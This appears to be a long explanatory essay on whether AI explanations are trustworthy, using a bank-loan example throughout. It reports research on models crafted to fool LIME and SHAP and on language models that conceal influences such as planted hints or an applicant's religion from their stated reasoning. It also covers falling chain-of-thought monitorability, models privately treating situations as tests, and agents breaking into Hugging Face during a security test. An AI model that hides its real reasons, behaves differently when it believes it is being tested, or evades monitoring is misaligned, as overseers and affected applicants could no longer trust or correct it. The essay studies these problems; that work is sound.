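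LIME ranked the harmless factor first for every defendant in the test, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. The version designed to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions about real defendants as the openly racist one, and the version designed to fool SHAP matched it 91% of the time. On German loan records, where the hidden factor was the applicant's sex, the trick worked against LIME for 91% of applicants and against SHAP for 85%.

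*SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence. A simpler precaution is to check the decisions themselves, since a table of results by race will show whether a system labels every black defendant high-risk. An auditor who submits test applications should also make them look like real ones.

### True figures and false conclusions

People may conclude more from an explanation than it supports, even when it is honest and its figures are correct. An applicant who learns that her low income contributed 0.075 will assume that earning a little more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this assumption can be wrong.

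"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" examines methods that explain a model's output by assigning each input factor an amount for its contribution. The main theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the amounts add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that a factor that doesn't interact with the others gets the amount it would get by itself. Shapley values meet both conditions. If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network can, these amounts alone don't guarantee a better-than-random guess about whether a small increase in a factor will raise or lower the output.

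Suppose that in one model, the loan applicant's estimate falls steadily from 0.27 to 0.18 as her monthly income rises from her actual €1,700 to an ordinary €2,600. In another, it rises from 0.27 to 0.31 at €2,000, then falls to 0.18. The Shapley values above use only the four estimates in the bank's table. If the two models agree on those four, low income has a Shapley value of 0.075 in both, even though an extra €300 a month would help her in the first model and hurt her in the second.

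Because the theorem shows only what can happen, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often it does. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and used the explanations to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a similar method for networks, were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method was clearly better than chance on images.

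Changing the input and running the model again does show which factors affect the output. Checking whether the output is sensitive to small changes in any of ten factors takes about 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of sensitive cases without false alarms, assuming the output doesn't jump too abruptly. That is a lot of computation for a hospital's largest image model but very little for a lending model. The applicant's question is even easier to answer, because the bank can run her file with an income of €1,800, €1,900 and so on, and send her the results.

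Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue more broadly in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, updated April 2026) that popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, can't reliably show whether a model or its decision is right, because these methods give importance to factors unrelated to what the model is predicting.

One of their examples is a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy person's reading is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 then means that a 40-year-old is ill but an 80-year-old is well. A good model has to subtract half the patient's age from the reading, so all these methods will report that age mattered. A doctor who knows that the disease has nothing to do with age might then reject a correct diagnosis. A counterfactual explanation would be that the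 model would have cleared the 40-year-old if he had been 80, which is true but doesn't help him.

A hiring model may likewise give weight to an applicant's race or sex because it is discriminating, or because it is removing that trait's effect from some other measurement. The weight alone doesn't show which. The standard test of faithfulness removes a factor and checks whether the predictions get worse. It can't distinguish the two cases either, because the blood-pressure model gets worse without age.

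These explanations correctly show that the model uses the patient's age in its calculation, but it is a mistake to treat an account of the calculation as evidence about the disease. Haufe and colleagues want developers to define the question an explanation should answer and then test their methods on artificial data where they know the correct answer. This seems right, but to judge the diagnosis, someone would still have to know how blood pressure varies with age, and that information isn't in the model.

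Most people who receive an explanation can't check it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people tried to predict an AI's decisions using explanations of varying correctness. Correctness affected how well they predicted, but not at every level, so some errors made no measurable difference. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

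### Models simple enough to read

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should stop trying to explain opaque models and build ones that people can read. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which person that is.

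An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while using different factors from the model. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula containing race to COMPAS scores and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Its scores could still be unfair, but the formula wasn't evidence of what the program calculates.

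Readable models also make it easier to spot mistakes and omissions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. The three-rule model that matches its accuracy uses only age and the number of past crimes. A judge can check those in a minute, and she can also see that the rules leave out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

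Readable models don't have to be that short. Caruana and colleagues used one that has a graph for each factor, showing how much each value adds to the risk, and a few heat maps for pairs of factors that interact. The prediction is the sum of these contributions, converted into a probability. When they trained it on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients, the graph for asthma showed the old mistake of giving asthmatic patients a lower risk. Other graphs showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. They could correct a graph by redrawing it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for doing this, which an editor used to give asthmatic patients an average risk and to smooth out a sudden jump between the ages of 86 and 87.

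Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and her team could read the results, which helped them find and correct faults in the data. Caruana and colleagues' results also support her view. Their readable model scored 0.857 on the pneumonia records, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a popular opaque method. When they predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best opaque one both scored about 0.78.

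Other results are less encouraging for readable models. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compares a neural network with a linear model that predicted children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia from the same measurements. The network accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of visits. The linear model's figure was 58% lower, which would put it at about 27%, and its average error was 44% larger. A plain linear model is among the least flexible readable models, so one with graphs and interactions might have closed part of the gap. Still, a hospital that used the linear model would be much worse prepared than one that used the network.

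*Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review article, objects that many real problems are too complex for readable models, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records and loan applications. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images, but says engineers can build some forms of readability into them without losing accuracy. A radiologist would still learn much less from these than a judge learns from three rules.

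A readable model can still mislead its readers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and *No silver bullet* points out that the path through it often includes answers that made no difference. Suppose a tree asks an applicant's age before asking about missed payments, but would refuse her at any age. A clerk who reads out the whole path will wrongly tell her that her age was one of the reasons. A program can quickly find and remove such steps, but a person reading the tree may miss them. Haufe and colleagues add that even the simplest linear model can subtract half a patient's age from the blood-pressure reading, and a reader who sees the weight on age may make the same mistake.

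The bank can train a readable model and a deep network on the same loan records and compare them, without settling this debate in general. If the network is barely better, as Rudin's experience with such data suggests, the bank has little excuse for using it. But if the bank buys its scores from a company that charges for each prediction, that company may never offer the comparison. Rudin observes that such a company could lose its profits if customers could use three published rules instead.

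## When a language model explains itself, is the account true?

A language model seems to avoid these problems, because nobody has to run LIME or read a graph to get an explanation. Suppose the bank uses one that reads loan applications as text, decides them, and answers questions about its decisions in plain English. The applicant asks why it refused her, and it replies that her missed payments and low income together made the loan too risky.

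The model produces this reply the same way as any other text. It takes in the application, the refusal and her question, and calculates how likely each possible next word is. The software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on a huge collection of human writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. If a clerk typed in a refusal the model had never made and asked for the reasons, the model would probably give some.

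The reply could still be true, because the network's internal results from reading the application remain available while it writes and could shape what it says. But training mostly rewards text for being likely or for satisfying people, and a reply can be likely and satisfying without reporting the calculation that led to the refusal.

The model may also write before it decides. This text is called its chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write a long one. Each word influences the words after it, so a chain of thought can help cause the decision, which a post-hoc explanation can't do. But the network does an enormous amount of calculation for every word, and a fact can influence the decision through those calculations without appearing in the text.

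### Planting an influence

To test whether a model's account is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced its answer. The easiest way is to add an influence themselves, by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it.

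In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning that left out the pattern. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes another of their tests, which used questions about two people from different social groups. Turpin and colleagues added a sentence of weak evidence and then swapped the groups in it. If the model's answer doesn't follow the evidence after the swap, the model may be relying on a stereotype, whatever reasons it gives.

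Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

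*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the chain of thought and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read the chain of thought would have found the hint in about 88% of these cases, compared with about 33% for someone who read only the answer. The 88% is probably too high, because the study searched the chains of thought for keywords, and a model can repeat the professor's remark while restating the question and then give different reasons for its answer.

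The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers count. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude model that judged the chains of thought rated 69.7% of them faithful, while a method based partly on keywords put the figure at 82.6%. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A percentage for how faithful language models are therefore means little without the definition behind it. But every family of models tested mentioned hints that involved social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for the bank, where the most likely undue influence is a colleague's note in the file that the applicant seems unreliable.

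### A sentence about religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the applicant's situation. They had seven language models act as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers. A separate model read a few applications and suggested facts that might matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing. For each fact, their program made two versions of every application it tested, one with the fact and one without, and compared the decisions. A fact counted as a hidden influence if it shifted the overall approval rate and the model cited it in no more than 30% of its responses in the pairs where the decision changed. A response that dismissed the fact as irrelevant counted as citing it, but one that only repeated the fact did not.

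One sentence about an applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 invented applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. For two versions of an application with identical finances, it wrote in one that the applicant's debts were too high for their income and in the other that their creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

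That last figure probably makes the model look worse than it was. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some decisions would have changed anyway. Suppose 220 decisions changed in favour of the minority applicants and 128 against them. The difference is 92, or 3.7% of 2,500, so religion might have caused only about a quarter of the 348 changes. If so, the model had no influence of religion to mention in the rest. But even if all its mentions of religion fell within that quarter, it would have left religion out in about half the cases where religion changed the decision.

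Models also disclosed many influences. In 83% of the combinations of model and fact where Arcuschin and colleagues found no hidden influence, the reason was that the model had cited the fact. They also use "bias" to mean any consistent shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. An employer might reasonably prefer a Spanish speaker, for example. But the loan applicant can't argue about whether her religion should count if the only reasons she receives are about her debts.

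### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless filler. The answer often stayed the same, so the model could have reached it without the text. Larger, more capable models tended to depend less on their chain of thought.

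This test shows whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to reach the decision, not whether that reasoning was a true account of the decision. A model that would have refused the applicant without writing out any reasoning may still have refused her for the reason it wrote down.

But when a model needs the text to reach its answer, reading it is much more informative. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before each word. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results for later use. Suppose the bank asks it to work out from eighteen months of statements how much an applicant has left after rent and bills. If the model can't hold all the monthly totals internally, it must write some of them down, and a loan officer can notice that it counted a tax refund as wages. Arcuschin and colleagues mention research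 that supports reading chains of thought on tasks this complex, but point out that the text can omit something that influenced the model even when it contains everything the model needed to write down.

The practical case for reading chains of thought is strongest when people are watching for serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, during a security test, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. An agent planning a break-in has a lot to work out, so its plans are likely to appear in the text. But a capable model can refuse an applicant with a low income and three missed payments without writing anything down, so written reasoning deserves less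 trust in that kind of decision.

More tasks are moving into this second group. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the opportunity to read models' reasoning might be fragile, and reports on recent models support this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", along with a large increase in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its chain of thought was still legible and informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

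OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how far they can control what their chains of thought contain. Better initial training and some changes in network design improved the first ability. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase the second. Neither ability proves that a given explanation is false, but because of both, OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

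### Reasoning that nobody outside can read

The bank may never see the chain of thought. For *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) collected models' reasoning about moral dilemmas. GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning encrypted, so they could not use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries, which may not accurately reflect the original reasoning. Several models with public weights returned the reasoning itself.

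Davies and Bearman explain that companies withhold the full chain of thought because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. Publishing it could also make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. If applicants complained about ugly remarks in the bank's chains of thought, the developer might train the model not to write them. Such training can teach a model to leave a consideration out of the text while still acting on it.

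Still, a reader who sees only the final answer can miss a good deal. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the final answer left out the hint in 63% of the cases where the chain of thought mentioned it. A bank that received only the answers would have seen no sign of those influences. Henselmans and colleagues also compared the types of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, in each model's reasoning and in the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two differed on at least 20% of the dilemmas. A different argument isn't necessarily false, but questioning a model about its justification may then test an argument it did not use to decide.

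Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the original reasoning and to relevant details of the network's design. They also want regular reports on how readable and faithful the reasoning is, and how much it helps people catch harmful behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each disclosed only part of this. Even with full access to the reasoning, an outside inspector could find an influence that the answer omits, but not one that the model never wrote down.

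### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers have to trace a model's calculation to compare its explanation directly with what happened inside the network. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for a simple sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

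The researchers built a simplified stand-in for the network, with parts that were easier to interpret, and used it to trace which parts contributed to the answer. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without any step that corresponds to carrying the 1.

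The model's account is a good justification, because the school method proves that the answer is 95, but it is false as an explanation. The model had presumably learned from human writing how people explain addition, and had separately learned to add. This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, who often gave a plausible cause of their behaviour instead of the real one. The false account does no harm here because anyone can check the sum. The same kind of mistake would matter a great deal if the bank's model described the standard way to assess a loan but had relied on the applicant's postcode.

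### Can models observe their own workings?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, gives evidence that language models can sometimes report on themselves, even though one gave a false account of how it did addition. The researchers recorded the internal pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added this pattern to the model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it very rarely reported an injection when there was none. In the successful trials, it mentioned the injection before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

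Another experiment resembles the one with the switched photographs. The researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When they also inserted the model's internal pattern for the word at an earlier point, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its reports were therefore more than storytelling, because they depended partly on its internal state, but the researchers could still mislead it about what it had intended.

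An ability that works a fifth of the time under favourable conditions is too unreliable for a refusal letter, though training may improve it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary models have some ability to describe internal activity that researchers give them as input, and that models trained on examples with known answers do substantially better. But those examples can cover only the few things researchers already know about a network's activity.

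Developers can also train chains of thought to be more faithful. One way is to change the facts that the reasoning presents as decisive and reward the model when its decision changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes this test as a training goal. A lending model that gave missed payments as the reason for a refusal would earn a reward only if a clean record changed its decision. This is a much better target than a human reader's approval, but it tests only the influences the model names, so it could miss an unnamed one such as religion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that methods of this kind improve particular measures of faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to others.

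### Translating the inside into words

Researchers can try to read a model's reasons from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of asking the model for them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns these numbers into English using two extra copies of the model. The first receives a set of activations and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must have captured much of what was in them.

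That theory has a gap, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both copies on ordinary summaries of text and penalised the describing copy for drifting too far from normal language. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line suggested that it would end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the new description back into numbers and used them to alter the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the description had identified, if imperfectly, something that affected the output.

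The method can reveal things that the model doesn't write. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, the descriptions suggested 16% of the time that it was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had assumed the writer was a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired English questions with replies in other languages.

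The descriptions can also be wrong, as when one mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasons is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. Even a true description can mislead. The method can show that a model has inferred someone's gender from a text, but a lending model might make that inference without using it in its decision. To find out, the bank would have to change the clues to the applicant's gender and run the application again.

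A full account of a large network still seems far off. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together, which proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about eighteen months. One reason he gives is that models do more of their thinking without writing it out, and he says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team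 does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Progress on the smaller parts continues. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a better way to read the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that individual units in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, although they usually detect harmful text less well than programs trained to do so. If Shone and Dunlap are right, looking for the unit that responds to missed payments may be less hopeless than it seemed. The bank would still need access to the network's internals, which companies that sell language models as an online service generally don't provide.

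### What the applicant can infer

The model's explanation to the applicant gave her missed payments and low income as the reasons for refusing her. The bank can test this claim by rerunning her application, but the explanation alone doesn't prove that those were the reasons.

She can infer much less from what the reply leaves out. Suppose that something improper, such as her religion, influences 10% of the model's refusals, and that the model never mentions it when it had no influence. If the model's answers mention the influence a third of the time when it is present, as with the planted hints, an answer that doesn't mention it lowers the chance that it affected her refusal from 10% to only about 7%. If she could read a chain of thought that mentioned such influences 88% of the time, finding no mention there would lower the chance to about 1%. But the 88% figure came from a keyword search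 for conspicuous hints, and a model may well mention a subtler influence less often.

She also can't ask the bank to test a reason that nobody has named. Someone first has to look for possible influences, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and compare decisions on hundreds or thousands of applications.

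## Can questioning tell good reasoning from a good story?

Language models learn from many human arguments, so they can often answer moral questions acceptably, with reasons, by imitating what people tend to write. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that cites the applicant's missed payments only because refusal letters usually do may perform well without being competent. Researchers who test faithfulness can alter her application or trace the network's calculations, but an oral examiner sees only the model's answers.

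Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that people credit models with moral expertise although nobody has a test for it. Models have in effect memorised the standard questions and the commentary on them, so examiners need to ask unfamiliar questions and vary both the details that should matter and those that shouldn't. For example, deceiving one's wife is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but whether it happens on a Tuesday should make no difference.

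Some evidence suggests that familiar wording helps models match human moral judgements. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled people's ratings less closely, though the size of the drop varied between models. Such a drop would be expected if some of the earlier resemblance came from imitation. Most tests would miss such imitation because they check whether a model's judgements match human ones, a practice Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise in *Beyond Verdicts*.

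### Letting the argument choose the questions

Henselmans and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an oral examination, comparing models' reasoning with their later justifications. They used moral dilemmas, which, like many disputed loan refusals, have no agreed answer, so they marked how well each model defended whatever answer it gave.

Their method relies on argument schemes, common patterns of argument such as appeals to consequences, analogy or expert opinion. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued dozens of these schemes and attached critical questions to each, which are standard challenges that anyone making that type of argument must be able to answer. Someone who appeals to an expert, for example, should be able to say whether that person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. Because the questions depend on the type of argument,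 an examiner can question both someone who argues from consequences and someone who argues from rules without first deciding which of them is right.

To illustrate the experiment, suppose a loan officer may make exceptions to the bank's cut-off. The applicant with the estimate of 0.27 tells the officer that she missed her payments while in hospital, but she has no documents to prove it and needs the money tomorrow. The officer has to decide whether to lend to her.

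1. The model under examination gives its verdict, and the researchers record both its reasoning beforehand and the justification it offers. Suppose it recommends refusal, because a default would leave the applicant deeper in debt.
2. Another model, acting as a judge, classifies this as an argument from consequences and fits the critical questions to the case. How likely is she to default? What is the evidence for that? What will happen to her without the loan?
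3. The examined model answers each question.
4. Two judges, both language models, mark each answer and then the defence as a whole.

The researchers put the reasoning and the justification through the last three phases separately. The judges apply the philosopher Trudy Govier's three criteria for a good argument: its premises are acceptable (reasonable to believe), they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they give adequate grounds for it.

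If the model's answer is that the applicant will almost certainly default, the premise isn't acceptable, because an estimate of 0.27 means she will probably repay. An answer that the bank has many branches may be true but is irrelevant. Her missed payments are an acceptable and relevant premise, but they don't give adequate grounds until the answer also addresses her explanation for them. Grounds are the hardest criterion to satisfy, because an argument can meet the other two and still fail this one.

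### How nine models defended themselves

Henselmans and colleagues put 200 dilemmas to nine models. Two judges marked each of the 3,389 usable defences, giving 6,778 sets of marks. A set counted as a failure if it included the lowest mark on at least one criterion, and 18.2% did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed 54.8% of the time, and Llama 3.3, which failed 50.6%, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. The other seven models together failed about 8% of the time, and one of them, GPT-5.4, failed only 1.0%.

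The models usually failed because their answers gave too little support for the conclusion, or because the defence as a whole left the critical questions unresolved. They hardly ever gave irrelevant answers. The weak answers contained words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than better ones, though they weren't short. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases. More often, a model that had recommended refusing the loan would say under questioning that refusal might be best in some circumstances, without withdrawing its recommendation.

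Henselmans and colleagues think these results count against the strongest version of the imitation worry, according to which a model that only imitates reasoning would be unable to defend the individual steps of its argument when challenged. This seems too generous. Models learn from replies to objections as well as from arguments, and Walton's questions are standard, so a good imitator should be able to answer them.

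Some of the failures were probably not faults, either. If the officer asks how likely the applicant is to default, "perhaps less than 27%, but I can't tell without her hospital records" is a better answer than a confident figure. The marking scheme records when a model narrows its claim, but it can't separate a sensible concession from an evasion, as the researchers acknowledge. Claude's high failure rate could therefore reflect worse arguments or more candour. Llama often ignored the required format, so the judges were marking a garbled record, which explains at least part of its result.

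The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6% of the time, and people settled the other 352 cases. That is good agreement, although two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine candidates. Favouritism doesn't explain the results, because GPT-5.4 found Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, and the judges disagreed about only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences. But both judges could miss the same flaws, and people wouldn't catch these because they reviewed only the cases on which the judges disagreed.

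When models changed the type of argument between their reasoning and their justification, they tended to shift toward arguments from consequences, which made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. An examiner who heard only the justifications would think the models gave outcomes more weight than they did in their reasoning. The models also scored about 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when defending their reasoning than when defending their justifications. This may be because the researchers pasted the reasoning back into the conversation, which gave the models more material.

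### Well-defended but unsteady

A model that defends its verdict well may still reach the opposite verdict if someone rewords the question. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested the same nine models in three simulated jobs, where each had to take or decline a single action:

- A monitoring system finds a developing chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act at once.
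- A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer.
- An assistant at a financial company can answer a customer's question about data policy or, as the company prefers, send her a link.

The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways without changing any fact or number, and raised the stakes through five levels. They ran every combination 100 times. For each model, the table shows the largest change that rewording alone produced at any one level, next to the model's failure rate in the other experiment.

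| Model | Failed defences | Largest change from rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 97 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 88 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 99 |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best, but it could act almost every time under one wording and almost never under another. It also had the lowest overall score for coherent decisions, 0.53 out of 1. In the data-policy scenario, six of the nine models split close to evenly between acting and not acting, even when the wording stayed the same.

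The models did usually respond consistently as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it came to half the customer's pension. But consistency isn't always good. Claude almost always answered the data-policy question directly, even when the customer said she would rather read the policy online and the legal team warned of errors in the internal documents.

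Three scripted scenarios are a small sample. They also differed from the 200 dilemmas, and the researchers ran them with a setting that makes models' answers more random. So neither experiment shows a model giving a strong defence of a decision that it would have reversed if the case had been reworded. Still, the results give the bank a good reason to run an application in several wordings before asking for a defence. If a new wording turns the applicant's refusal into an approval, and the model can defend both, she can't judge which decision was right by the quality of the defence.

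### Building a question that could expose a contradiction

A lawyer cross-examining a witness asks about the implications of something the witness has said, rather than following a standard list of questions. Villa and colleagues built a program that questions language models in the same way.

One of their test questions describes a charity dinner where a Jewish guest is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and asks who is giving. The model being tested replied that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then chose the Sikh guest. The program breaks the question and the reply into short statements, such as "donating items is giving items", and looks for statements that connect. It then writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Is donating items giving?", and predicts how a consistent model would answer. To be consistent with its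 choice, the model would have to answer no to that question, so answering yes would be a contradiction.

Human raters gave 45% of the program's attempts the top mark, meaning the question could reveal a contradiction and came with the right prediction. Another 30% failed outright, producing no usable question or no prediction. When the researchers simply asked a language model to write the questions, 38% got the top mark and only 7% failed outright, but many of the rest could not have revealed a contradiction. Excluding outright failures, which a computer can easily detect, 64% of the program's questions got the top mark, compared with 41% of the language model's.

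These figures come from only 20 explanations by one older model, and they describe only the questions. Villa and colleagues didn't measure how often the questions caught a bad explanation. They also point out that an explanation can be consistent without being faithful. If a lending model refuses people because of their religion, its explanations could consistently give debt as the reason, however many follow-up questions it gets.

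### An argument over the marking scheme

Examiners can also mark a model against a list of points that a good answer should cover. *MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning this way with 1,000 dilemmas. Its 23,018 marking criteria were written by 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who weighted each one from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point.

On average, the models' reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who relied on the tutors might think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments.

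Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of this to the test. They asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. Lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the points on the philosophers' lists, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68–72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models could identify more of the relevant points than their ordinary answers included. They also argue that 44% of the human criteria were too specific and broke the test's own rules. After two language models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

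The original scores don't show that models are worse than people. In *MoReBench*, experts wrote answers of about 500 words that were meant to be good, and these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. But the rewritten test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on it, less than a point below GPT-5.4, so the test barely separates the two.

In both versions, a model can also earn marks for listing a consideration without using it, an objection Kierans, Dutt and colleagues raise in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. A lending model, for example, might list a hospital stay as a possible excuse for missed payments and still refuse everyone who has missed any. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing points and organising them into an argument are different tasks, and that their results don't settle whether models reach judgements for the right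 reasons.

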